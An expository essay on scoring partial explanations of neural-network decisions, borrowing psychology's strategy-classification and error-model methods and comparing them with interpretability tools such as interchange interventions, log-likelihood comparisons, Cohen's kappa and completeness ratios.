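# Judging partial explanations of neural networks with the methods of cognitive modelling

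## What is a partial explanation of a network's decisions?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts automatically. No programmer writes the rules it follows, and nobody can simply read them off the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules, but they often end up with a partial explanation, one that correctly predicts most of a network's decisions but not the rest. Psychologists who study choice have had the same problem with people for decades. They write each candidate explanation as a formal model that makes a prediction for each choice, compare the models, and test whether one person uses more than one procedure. Researchers have applied some of these methods to networks, but have so far used others only on people or animals.

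The safe way to answer "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" is to convert both lengths to one unit and compare them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models (networks that learn to continue text) on such questions and found that a cruder account fits better. In this account, the answer depends on a weighted sum of two cues: which side has the bigger number and which side has the bigger unit. In one small network comparing metric lengths, the cues accounted for about 82 percent of the variance in how strongly the network favoured one answer, which is different from predicting 82 percent of its answers. The rest of the variance is unexplained. The two cues favour different answers for 110 cm and 1.2 m, and the networks make most of their mistakes on close pairs like this one.

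### Decisions, mechanisms and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A network's decision is the output it selects for one input, such as a language model's answer token or a game-playing network's move. A trial is one input and the decision on it. If the program always selects the most probable output, the same input produces the same decision, except in rare cases where rounding differences between machines change it.

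The simplest score for an explanation is agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same answer. A mechanistic explanation also describes the internal steps by which the network gets from input to decision, so it can be wrong even when it predicts every answer correctly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual work as taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The parts may be single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. For the comparison of lengths, a circuit might consist of the heads that bring numeral and unit together and the neurons that turn the result into an answer.

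Networks are hard to divide into parts with separate functions. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and so do attention heads. This is one reason to start by writing down a small algorithm and then look for it inside the network. Such an algorithm, expressed as variables and the rules that link them, is called a high-level causal model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One high-level causal model has a variable for the sum of x and y, and a rule that adds z to it. Another adds y and z first.

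Both models give the correct total on every input. If the network also adds perfectly, each has 100 percent agreement with it. No amount of ordinary testing will then distinguish the models, so the test has to examine the network's internal computation.

### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state with the value that part takes on another input. Suppose researchers think some location in the network holds x + y. They run the network on a source input, say (6, 1, 5), and copy the state at that location. Then they run it on a base input, say (2, 3, 4), paste the copied state at the same location, and let the computation finish. Without the swap, the output would be 9. The expected output after the swap depends on what the location holds.

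| What the location holds | Value copied from (6, 1, 5) | Output predicted for (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| y + z | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| x + z | 11 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x + y + z | 12 | 12 |

An output of 11 therefore supports the first account over the other three. Other numbers may not distinguish the accounts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the procedure with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, where the predicted output is 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. A swap between those two inputs could show that the location matters, but not which two numbers the network adds there.

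One swap proves little, so researchers run many and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions whose result the explanation predicts. In a notation slightly simpler than that of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{s}(b) = H_{s}(b)\,\big]$$

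D is the set of pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N_s(b) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, and H_s(b) is the output of the high-level causal model after the matching swap of its own variable. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If 70 out of 100 swaps match the explanation's predictions, the IIA is 0.70.

The quantity may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first train a search procedure to find the combination of neurons that behaves most like the variable, then measure IIA on fresh pairs.

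The score is easier to interpret with the chance level and a sense of how much of the computation the explanation covers. Sasaki and colleagues balanced their tests so that half the swaps should change the answer, which puts guessing at 0.5. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The explanation that the network already holds the full total scored perfectly at every layer, but they call it trivial because it leaves the whole computation unexplained. Explanations that include a partial sum are informative, but they were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

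### Process models of human choice

In psychology, the counterpart of a mechanistic explanation is a process model, a formal account of the steps behind a choice that is precise enough to predict the choice on each trial. A strategy is a particular procedure for making decisions, and a great many experiments have tested the same two strategies for choosing between options against each other.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who does not know the answer can fall back on cues. Does the city have a football team in the top league? Is it a state capital? Each cue has a validity, which is the probability that the city with the cue is the larger one when only one of the two has it:

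$$v_i = P\big(\text{city } a \text{ is larger} \mid a \text{ has cue } i \text{ and } b \text{ does not}\big)$$

Among German cities of more than 100,000 people, the football team had a validity of 0.87.

In take-the-best, the person goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that favours one city over the other, and chooses that city. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* describes these steps as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule, and gives the example of someone who recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena is not, and then stops searching. In the original version, the person first checks whether they have heard of only one of the two cities and, if so, chooses it.

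For each option, weighted adding multiplies the value of every cue by that cue's weight and sums the products. It then picks the option with the higher total. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, a review of the brain research on such strategies, defines it this way and notes that the weights may be objective or subjective.

The strategies can lead to different decisions. In an example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, a person has heard of both cities. City a has the best cue in its favour, with a validity of 0.9, and city b has the next two, with validities of 0.8 and 0.7. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and chooses a. Weighted adding, which also gives each city 0.8 for being a familiar name, totals 1.7 for a and 2.3 for b, and chooses b. A pair like this is a diagnostic input, one on which rival explanations predict different decisions. But the prediction depends on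 how weighted adding is defined. This version counts only evidence in a city's favour. If it also subtracts for each cue that a city is known to lack, the totals become 1.0 and 0.8, and it chooses a. "People weigh up the evidence" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies such details.

In the experiment behind *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, people could look up six cues before each choice. Weighted adding predicted 80 percent of their choices, and take-the-best predicted 71.4 percent. The two strategies made different predictions on 39 percent of the trials, and on those trials their accuracy fell to 60 and 40 percent. Much of each strategy's success therefore came from trials where both made the same prediction.

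A process model must also do more than predict choices, though psychologists disagree about what else it must do. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, asked 62 researchers to classify 116 well-known models and found little consensus. They propose that a process model must have intermediate stages between input and output, and must make testable predictions about those stages. By this definition, prospect theory, an account of choice between gambles, is not a process model, because it gives a formula for the value of a gamble but doesn't specify in what order, if any, the mind computes the parts. The priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles that checks one reason after another, does have stages, and it predicts that people will be faster when an early reason decides the choice. Jarecki and colleagues report that studies of how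 people search for information supported its predictions about choices but not those about the process.

### People and networks as subjects

A strategy in cognitive modelling, such as take-the-best, corresponds closely to a high-level causal model in interpretability, and the strategy's intermediate steps correspond to the model's variables. In both fields, an explanation can fit the answers but get the steps wrong, so researchers want evidence about the steps themselves. Psychologists infer the steps from response times, the information people look up, or brain recordings, while interpretability researchers can directly change a step in the network.

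Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems". Researchers can run a network again on the same input with no memory of the first run. A person remembers the question, gets tired, learns, and may answer differently for no reason anyone can find. So when an explanation misses one of a person's choices, the cause may be that the person was inconsistent. Inconsistency can't explain a miss when a network always takes its most probable output, so the explanation must have left out something in the computation that produced the decision.

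The number of trials differs as much. Sasaki and colleagues fitted their accounts to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 more. In the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues could use all 1,000 possible inputs and swap between every ordered pair of them, giving nearly a million interventions for each account. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 83 cities form only 3,403 pairs, but few volunteers would be willing to judge them all.

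Unlike a person, a network can also be trained again from the start. Researchers can keep the design and data the same, change the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), and check whether the second network learns the same strategy.

Researchers who study networks do not have every advantage over psychologists. Outsiders can study many commercial language models only through their answers, so most researchers cannot look inside them. Psychologists also start with some idea of what a mind can do. Jarecki and colleagues ask modellers to connect the steps they propose to what psychologists know of human capacities, such as the limits of memory. The requirement is loose enough to allow for new processes, but it gives modellers one way to compare models that predict the same choices. Researchers know much less about what networks can do. Sharkey and colleagues cite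 a small network that learned to do addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, by using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a list of strategies borrowed from human psychology might not have included it.

### Cognitive models that researchers have fitted to language models

Researchers have already applied psychologists' models to language models, mostly using behaviour alone. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models and 360 people two gambling tasks and a card-sorting task. In one of the gambling tasks, players draw repeatedly from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Li and colleagues fitted the choices with a standard four-parameter learning model, whose parameters include a learning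 rate and an aversion to losses. All five language models had higher fitted learning rates than people and chose more consistently.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a cognitive model of tact to a language model's choices. A speaker has privately given a friend's cake between one and five stars, and the language model picks one of eight things for the speaker to say. The cognitive model scores each remark by a weighted sum of how well it serves three aims: to inform, to be kind, and to be seen as having a certain balance of the two. Fitting the cognitive model to the language model's choices gives estimates of the weights. Instructing the language model to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions do in people.

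A third case comes closer to comparing strategies. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had two language models choose between two options 100 times, with feedback after each choice. On average, the models' choices resembled people's. From trial to trial, however, the models mostly chose whichever option had the higher payoff in the previous round, while people drew on a longer stretch of experience. The same data show that a close match in one task is not enough to identify a model's strategy. When each prompt included the full history, "choose the option with the higher payoff last time" and "stay after a win, otherwise switch" each matched 98 percent of GPT-4o mini's choices in one task, because the two strategies nearly always call for the same choice there. In a second task, with different payoffs, they matched 76 and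 44 percent, respectively.

None of these studies examines the inside of a network. Murthy and colleagues included models with publicly available weights, yet fitted only the models' choices. A loss-aversion parameter fitted in this way summarises a pattern of choices, but does not show whether anything inside the network handles losses separately from gains. Jarecki and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions about process from output data alone.

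### Ninety percent

Prediction rates around 90 percent are not rare. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that one simple rule, choosing the city you have heard of over the one you have not, predicted individual people's choices in about 90 to 100 percent of cases. Suppose the rule that adds up a number cue and a unit cue predicted 90 percent of a network's answers about lengths. What could we conclude about the network?

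The rule might be mostly right. The network might combine the two cues on every input, while some small further influence, such as which length comes first in the question, changes one answer in ten. The explanation would then need only an error model, which is an assumption about how often and where decisions depart from the rule.

The rule might instead be right about only some inputs. The network might combine the cues on 80 percent of inputs and do something unrelated on the other 20 percent. With two possible answers, the rule would still match about half of that 20 percent by chance, so it would match about 90 percent of the decisions overall. The true account would then be a mixture of two or more strategies.

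The rule might instead be wrong about how the network decides every pair. Suppose the network converts the units properly each time, and the cues happen to point to the correct answer in nine of every ten pairs on the test. Agreement would still be 90 percent, but it would fall sharply on a new set of pairs in which the cues mislead. Pîslar and colleagues raise the same worry about interventions. If 70 percent of the swaps succeed, the analysis may be mostly successful, or the high-level model may be "a completely misleading explanation" of the network.

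## How does an explanation assign a probability to each decision?

A rule that adds up a number cue and a unit cue gives one answer for each pair of lengths. Read literally, it gives that answer a probability of 1 and the other answer a probability of 0. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to the observed decisions. If the trials are independent, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual decisions, so one wrong prediction makes the likelihood zero. A rule that correctly predicts 99 decisions out of 100 then has the same likelihood as a rule that predicts none of them.

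An error model removes the zero. The simplest one assumes that the decision departs from the strategy's prediction with the same probability, ε, on every trial. If S(x) is the prediction for input x and there are two options, the probability of decision d is

$$P(d \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } d = S(x) \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } d \neq S(x) \end{cases}$$

Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, call this the "trembling hand" assumption, meaning that a person follows one strategy but sometimes picks the wrong option. They point out that people keep varying their answers to the same choice even over repeated sessions. With more than two options, the error model must also divide the error probability ε among the wrong answers, which is awkward for a language model that could produce any of many thousands of tokens. Sasaki and colleagues did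 not have this problem because their networks consistently answered with one of the two quantities in the question.

### Classifying a strategy from choices alone

In 2003 the psychologists Bröder and Schiffer used the constant error rate to work out which strategy a person follows. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) gives the formulas, and *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) reproduces the original example.

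Researchers first sort the inputs into types by their pattern of cues. They then work out what each strategy would choose for each type. The example has four cues, numbered from the most valid to the least, and three types of pair. Besides take-the-best and weighted adding, it includes equal weights, a strategy that counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores their validity.

| Type | Cues the first option has | Cues the second option has | Take-the-best | Weighted adding | Equal weights |
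|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 | first | first | first |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | first | second | second |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | first | first | guess |

Suppose a person sees ten pairs of each type, and picks the first option 9 times on type 1, twice on type 2 and 8 times on type 3. Weighted adding matches 9 + 8 + 8 = 25 of the 30 choices. The next step is to fit one error rate for each strategy. The value that makes the observed choices most probable is simply the share of misses, here 5/30. With n_j trials of type j, of which m_j match the strategy, the likelihood is

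$$L = \prod_j (1-\varepsilon)^{m_j}\,\varepsilon^{\,n_j-m_j}$$

If a strategy guesses on some type, each choice of that type gets a probability of 0.5 and does not count towards ε. The product of many probabilities is tiny, so researchers usually use the natural logarithm of the likelihood, and a less negative value is better.

| Strategy | Matches | Fitted ε | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 25 of 30 | 0.17 | −13.5 |
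| Equal weights | 17 of 20, and 10 guesses | 0.15 | −15.4 |
| Take-the-best | 19 of 30 | 0.37 | −19.7 |
| Guessing throughout | – | – | −20.8 |

The method classifies this person as a user of weighted adding. Counting matches would have favoured equal weights, which matches 85 percent of the choices it makes a prediction about, against 83 percent for weighted adding. But equal weights makes no prediction for the ten pairs of type 3, so it is treated as guessing on them, which lowers its log-likelihood by 6.9. Weighted adding correctly predicts eight of those ten choices. Glöckner warns that merely counting matches introduces this bias.

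The error rate has to be the same for every type. If each type had its own, the fitted rates would just reflect how often the person matched the strategy on that type, and nearly any set of choices would fit. With a single rate, a strategy fits badly if its misses are concentrated in one type, and researchers can test for this separately. They also usually cap ε, because a strategy that needs an error rate near one half predicts almost nothing. Glöckner suggests 0.30 when there are few trials, which would rule out take-the-best here. Davis-Stober and Brown compare caps of 0.03 and 0.20, and argue that researchers should choose the cap beforehand and for theoretical reasons.

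Psychologists have used this classification on people, in inference tasks like this one and in choices between gambles. Researchers studying networks have mostly used other scores. Horowitz and Plonsky counted matches, and Sasaki and colleagues used regression. But the method doesn't require a human subject, and pairs of lengths also fall into types, according to which side has the bigger number, which has the bigger unit, and by how much.

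### Errors that depend on how strongly a strategy favours an option

A constant error rate implies that a strategy fails as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. That might be true of someone who calculates every total exactly and occasionally presses the wrong button, but it isn't true of someone who senses roughly which side has more in its favour, because that person makes more errors when the two sides are close.

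The usual remedy is a softmax, a formula that turns the strength of a preference into a probability. If a strategy gives options a and b the values u_a and u_b, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u_a}}{e^{\beta u_a}+e^{\beta u_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_a-u_b)}}$$

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes β = 0 as guessing and a large β as making the choice practically deterministic. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) adds a separate lapse rate, the probability that a uniform guess replaces the softmax choice. This allows for occasional misses on very easy inputs, where a softmax alone might give a miss a probability of one in a million.

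Weighted adding illustrates the effect on the three types of pair. Suppose the cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A cue with a validity of 0.5 carries no information, so a sensible weight is the validity minus 0.5, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 0.9 against 0.4 on type 1, 0.4 against 0.5 on type 2, and 0.9 against 0.6 on type 3. The strategy's expected error rates on the three types are 12, 40 and 23 percent with β = 4, and 1, 27 and 5 percent with β = 10.

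Bröder and Schiffer's method treats such a pattern as a failure of the strategy. Moshagen and Hilbig, who generalised the method in 2014, showed that this is a serious problem. When they simulated people who use weighted adding with β = 4, the original method identified fewer than 30 percent of them correctly and left most of the others unclassified.

Their generalisation drops the single error rate but does not commit to any particular β. Weighted adding has the largest difference between totals on type 1 and the smallest on type 2, so however noisy the person is, the error rates should satisfy

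$$\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_3 \le \varepsilon_2 \le 0.5$$

Writing ε₃ as a fraction of ε₂, and ε₁ as a fraction of ε₃, keeps the error rates in the order ε₁ ≤ ε₃ ≤ ε₂. Suppose a person sees 100 pairs of each type and departs from weighted adding on 20 pairs of type 1, 40 of type 2 and 30 of type 3. The fitted values ε₂ = 0.40, ε₃ = 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 and ε₁ = 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.20 then match the data perfectly. If the person had made more errors on type 3 than on type 2, no permitted values would match those rates, and the result would count against the strategy. The same comparison can include a strategy with constant error and one that predicts an exact probability for each type. The ordered version can fit many more patterns than the constant one, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for flexibility.

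They also tried both versions on 79 people, who judged products from four expert ratings. The original method left more than a third of them unclassified. The generalised method left three unclassified and assigned a clear majority to weighted adding with ordered errors. Most of the people the original method could not classify had apparently been weighing the evidence and making more errors on close pairs.

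For networks, the error model can decide whether a result counts for or against an explanation. Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons by the difference between the logarithms of the two quantities. Accuracy was high when the difference was large and fell sharply as it approached zero. A network that converts units should show this pattern if it chooses by a softmax over the difference, but not if it errs at a constant rate. With β = 5, for instance, the softmax network would choose correctly 55 percent of the time between 110 cm and 1.2 m, and 99 percent of the time between 110 cm and 12 m. So the drop in accuracy does not on its own distinguish imprecise conversion from the sum of two cues.

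### Ninety matches against eighty-five

Suppose two explanations, A and B, compete to predict a network's decisions on 100 inputs with two options each. A matches 90 decisions and B matches 85. With constant error, the fitted rates are 0.10 and 0.15, and the log-likelihoods are

$$\ln L_A = 90\ln 0.90 + 10\ln 0.10 \approx -32.5$$

$$\ln L_B = 85\ln 0.85 + 15\ln 0.15 \approx -42.3$$

Guessing gives 100 ln 0.5, or about −69.3. The difference between A and B is about 9.8, and e to that power is about 17,000. The observed decisions are therefore about 17,000 times as probable under A as under B.

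Five matches can produce such a large number because each one multiplies the likelihood. At an error rate of 0.10, a match has a probability of 0.9 and a miss has a probability of 0.1, so turning one miss into a match makes the data nine times as probable. Turning five misses into matches makes the data 9⁵, or 59,049, times as probable. The actual factor is smaller, at 17,000, because B has its own, higher error rate, which makes its misses more probable.

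The difference can be hidden by a shortcut that uses the probability of the number of matches instead of the probability of the particular choices. Glöckner introduces the method with an example in which a person's ten choices match take-the-best six times and equal weights eight times, and gives likelihoods of 0.25 and 0.30. These are the probabilities of getting exactly six and exactly eight matches, and ten choices can contain six matches in more ways than they can contain eight. The particular choices the person made have probabilities of 0.0012 under take-the-best and 0.0067 under equal weights, so the ratio is 5.6, not 1.2. In the example with 100 inputs, the same shortcut would reduce the ratio from 17,000 to 1.2. Glöckner's full formula avoids the problem because it counts choices separately for each type, which makes the number of possible arrangements the same for every strategy,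 so it cancels out of the ratio.

The multiplication also assumes that the trials are independent. Given the explanation and its error rate, a miss on one input must not change the probability of a miss on another. Glöckner notes that people's answers to repeated items of one type are highly correlated. A network that gets each question in a fresh prompt carries nothing over from the previous one, but the inputs may still be related. If an explanation misses 110 cm against 1.2 m, it will probably also miss 111 cm against 1.2 m. In the extreme case, the 100 inputs might be 20 questions in five nearly identical versions each, with the same result for all five. There would then be only 20 independent trials, and the factor in favour of A would be about 7.

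Drawing the inputs at random from the set of interest solves most of this problem. Even then, the factor of 17,000 compares two complete accounts, each with its constant error, and both could be false. It also does not measure how sure we can be that A will match more decisions than B on new inputs. That depends on how many inputs they disagree on. If they disagree on only five, A is right on all five, and two equally good explanations would produce that result one time in 32. If they disagree on 25, A is right on 15 and B on 10, and two equally good explanations would give A at least that large a lead about one time in five, even though the likelihoods are the same as in the first case.

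### What the error rate means for a deterministic network

A psychologist can estimate a person's inconsistency by asking the same question ten times and seeing how often the answer changes. This inconsistency may account for some of ε. The same test finds almost no inconsistency in a network that always selects its most probable output. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small language model twice over the same text, one sequence at a time, and the most probable token never changed.

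The network's top token can change when a server processes several requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that computers round the intermediate results of long sums, so the total depends on the order in which they add the terms, which the batch size may affect. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put the sequences into batches of 32, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the network's scores (logits) for its two leading tokens had been within 0.05 of each other. At that rate, batching would account for about one miss in 500 trials, while an explanation that matches 90 percent of decisions would miss 50. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that removes this variation.

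Long answers are less stable because one changed token can alter everything after it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, without the remedy they were testing, 53.8 percent of a network's written solutions to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token between single and batched runs. If the decision under study is a final answer after a page of reasoning, researchers should check how often that answer changes before they treat the network as deterministic.

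For a one-token answer, nearly every miss is repeatable, and the error rate ε measures what the explanation leaves out. An ε of 0.10 means that the explanation fails on 10 percent of the inputs tested. The network departs from the rule every time on those inputs and never on the others. The figure depends on how the researchers chose the inputs, so a test with more close pairs of lengths would probably give a different ε for the same network and rule.

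The likelihood still makes sense if nothing is random, because we can read it as a measure of compression. Recording 100 two-way decisions with no explanation takes 100 bits. Someone who has explanation A and knows its error rate needs about 47 bits to record which decisions differ from its predictions. With explanation B, it takes about 61 bits. These figures are the negative log-likelihoods divided by ln 2.

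Running the network again on the same inputs therefore adds no evidence. A hundred inputs run ten times each still count as a hundred trials. To get more trials of the same type, researchers need new inputs with the same pattern of cues, such as other numbers in the same units.

### Sampling and rewording

Networks do not always select their most probable output. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the setting that controls this, called temperature. At zero the program takes the most likely token, and above zero it draws the next token at random, with the network's probabilities as weights. For logits z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

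$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

This is also a softmax, with 1/T in place of β. But here the formula describes what the program does with the network's logits, and researchers set T themselves. In a process model, β is an assumption about how a strategy's preferences turn into choices, and researchers have to estimate it.

Sampling introduces noise, which limits how accurately any explanation can predict a network's decisions. If a network gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the best possible prediction will match about 70 percent of its sampled decisions on that input. Researchers can calculate this limit exactly if they can see the probabilities, and can otherwise estimate it by asking the question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

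Published fits to language models do not always separate this noise from gaps in the explanation. Horowitz and Plonsky report results at a temperature of 1, although they found that temperature made very little difference. For one of their gambling tasks, Li and colleagues fitted a choice-consistency parameter similar to β. By this measure, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek were close to deterministic, while the other language models and people varied more. A low value of the parameter could come from random sampling or from a systematic influence on the choices that the fitted formula leaves out.

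Rewording a question changes the input, so a deterministic network may well answer differently, and it will give the same answer every time it sees the new wording. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped the order of the two quantities in 5,000 questions, one of their networks picked the same quantity in 93.9 percent of cases. Deleting trailing zeros, so that 1.230 became 1.23, changed only 1.7 percent of the decisions it could have affected.

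The two-cue rule ignores the order of the quantities, so it predicts the same winner in both versions of a question. It must therefore be wrong about one version in the 6.1 percent of cases where the network's choice changed. Across both versions, it will miss at least 3 percent of the decisions, whatever its weights. Adding a term for position could remove those misses. A researcher who isn't interested in position may reasonably leave them in ε, but they still reflect regular behaviour by the network.

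### Scoring probabilities and margins instead of choices

A decision records which answer won but not by how much. Researchers with access to a network's outputs can use the probabilities themselves. Let p_t be the network's probability for one of two answers on trial t, and q_t the explanation's. A natural score is

$$\sum_t \big[\,p_t \ln q_t + (1-p_t)\ln(1-q_t)\,\big]$$

Scoring an explanation on the network's probabilities gives the average log-likelihood that would result from sampling each answer an unlimited number of times at a temperature of 1. This can reverse the ranking obtained by scoring on the network's choices. Suppose the network gives "1.2 m" a probability of 0.6, one explanation predicts 0.6, and another predicts 0.95. At temperature zero the network answers "1.2 m", so the second explanation scores better on the choice, with a log-likelihood of −0.05 against −0.51. On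 the probabilities it scores worse, with −1.23 against −0.67. The second explanation is therefore better for predicting what the network will output, while the first more accurately describes how close the two answers were in probability. Batching adds a little noise to this score too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

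Sasaki and colleagues instead scored a margin, which is the average log-probability per token of one answer minus that of the other. Its sign shows which answer the network favours, and its size shows by how much. Researchers can also average margins, but not conflicting decisions, to cancel out influences they don't care about. In a version of the test with answers labelled A and B, Sasaki and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averaged the two margins.

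Margins helped with the problem that accuracy could not settle, whether the network converts units imprecisely or adds up two cues. Over all metric lengths, the true difference between the quantities accounted for 69 percent of the variance in one network's margins, and the two cues for 82 percent. If deviations from the predicted margins follow a normal distribution, these shares of variance, written R², translate into likelihoods:

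$$\ln L_1 - \ln L_2 = \frac{n}{2}\,\ln\frac{1-R_2^2}{1-R_1^2}$$

For 100 comparisons, the two cues would lead by about 26 units of log-likelihood. The contrast was much greater for close pairs, in which one length is at most about 1.6 times the other. Among these pairs, the true difference accounted for 2 percent of the variance and the two cues for 76 percent. The true difference was bound to predict less here because it hardly varies, but the network's preferences still varied a good deal, in line with the cues.

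The lead over all pairs was less secure, because the true difference predicted the margins best overall once Sasaki and colleagues had passed each quantity through an S-shaped curve, which flattens the largest differences. It still did badly on close pairs. Most of the variation in margins comes from how strongly the network favours an answer, and on easy pairs this strength has little effect on which answer it gives. An explanation can therefore predict the margins well overall and still fail on close pairs, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

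## What does predicting 90 percent of decisions show?

A prediction rate means little on its own. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 percent accuracy would be a striking success in predicting stock movements from past returns, but a very poor result in predicting the movement of the Earth from the positions of the sun and planets. To judge 90 percent agreement with a network, we need to compare it with a floor, the agreement someone could reach with no insight into how the network works, and a ceiling, the best agreement any predictor could reach from the same information.

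### Floors

The lowest baseline is chance. A random guess agrees with the network half the time when there are two possible answers, and one time in fourteen when there are fourteen. Always predicting the network's most common answer usually gives a higher baseline. If a network picks the first of two lengths on 60 percent of questions, always predicting the first scores 60 percent.

A third baseline, the network's own accuracy, is often much higher when the network is competent. The explanation "the network answers correctly" describes no internal step and fits every competent network equally well, so it does not explain the mechanism. Yet anyone with the answer key can use it to predict every decision, and those predictions will match the network's decisions as often as the network is correct. If a network is right 95 percent of the time, a detailed explanation with 90 percent agreement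 predicts its decisions less accurately than the answer key does.

Accuracy also makes unrelated systems agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate how much. If two systems are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have nothing to do with each other, the expected share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

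Two unrelated systems that are each right 90 percent of the time will therefore match in this sense on 82 percent of inputs. With only two possible answers, that is the same as giving the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, subtracts the expected overlap from the observed overlap and rescales the result:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

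A κ of 0 means no more overlap than accuracy alone would produce, and a κ of 1 means complete overlap. For the empty explanation, p₁ is 1, so the expected and observed overlaps both equal the network's accuracy, and κ is 0 whether the network is right 60 percent or 99 percent of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with sixteen image-recognition networks that classified the same pictures. Errors coincided even more among the networks than among the people. The κ between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. A κ near zero is good evidence that two systems use different strategies, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they use the same one, since two different procedures can give the same output on every input, as two sorting algorithms do. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in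 Error Consistency* (2025), κ is also undefined when both systems are perfect, and a difference between their accuracies limits how high κ can be.

### Ceilings and completeness

If a network always selects its most probable output, a predictor that has the whole input can in principle be right every time, because running the network again would give the same output. The maximum accuracy is lower if the network samples its answers, or if the explanation uses only some features of the input. For one network that Sasaki and colleagues tested, for example, a predictor that ignores the order of the two quantities can be right at most about 97 percent of the time when each question appears in both orders.

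Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, combine floor and ceiling in a ratio that they call completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

E_naive is the prediction error of the floor, E_model is the error of the explanation, and E_irreducible is the error of the best possible predictor that uses the same features. If an explanation agrees with a network on 90 percent of decisions and the ceiling is 97 percent, its completeness depends heavily on the floor.

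| Floor | Agreement of the floor | Completeness of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two answers | 50% | 40/47 = 85% |
| The commonest answer | 60% | 30/37 = 81% |
| "The network answers correctly" | 88% | 2/9 = 22% |

The ceiling matters just as much. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, an outcome is either 0 or 1 and depends on two features, each present or absent. A simple rule predicts 0 if neither is present, 1 if both are, and 0.5 if only one is. If the outcome is a coin toss whenever only one feature is present, the rule's mean squared error is 0.125, and no other rule can improve on it. If instead the outcome is 1 with a probability of 0.9 when only the first feature is present, and 0.1 when only the second is, the rule's error is still 0.125, but a rule with a separate weight for each feature would reduce it to 0.045. Against a floor that always predicts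 0.5, the simple rule's completeness is 100 percent in the first case and 61 percent in the second.

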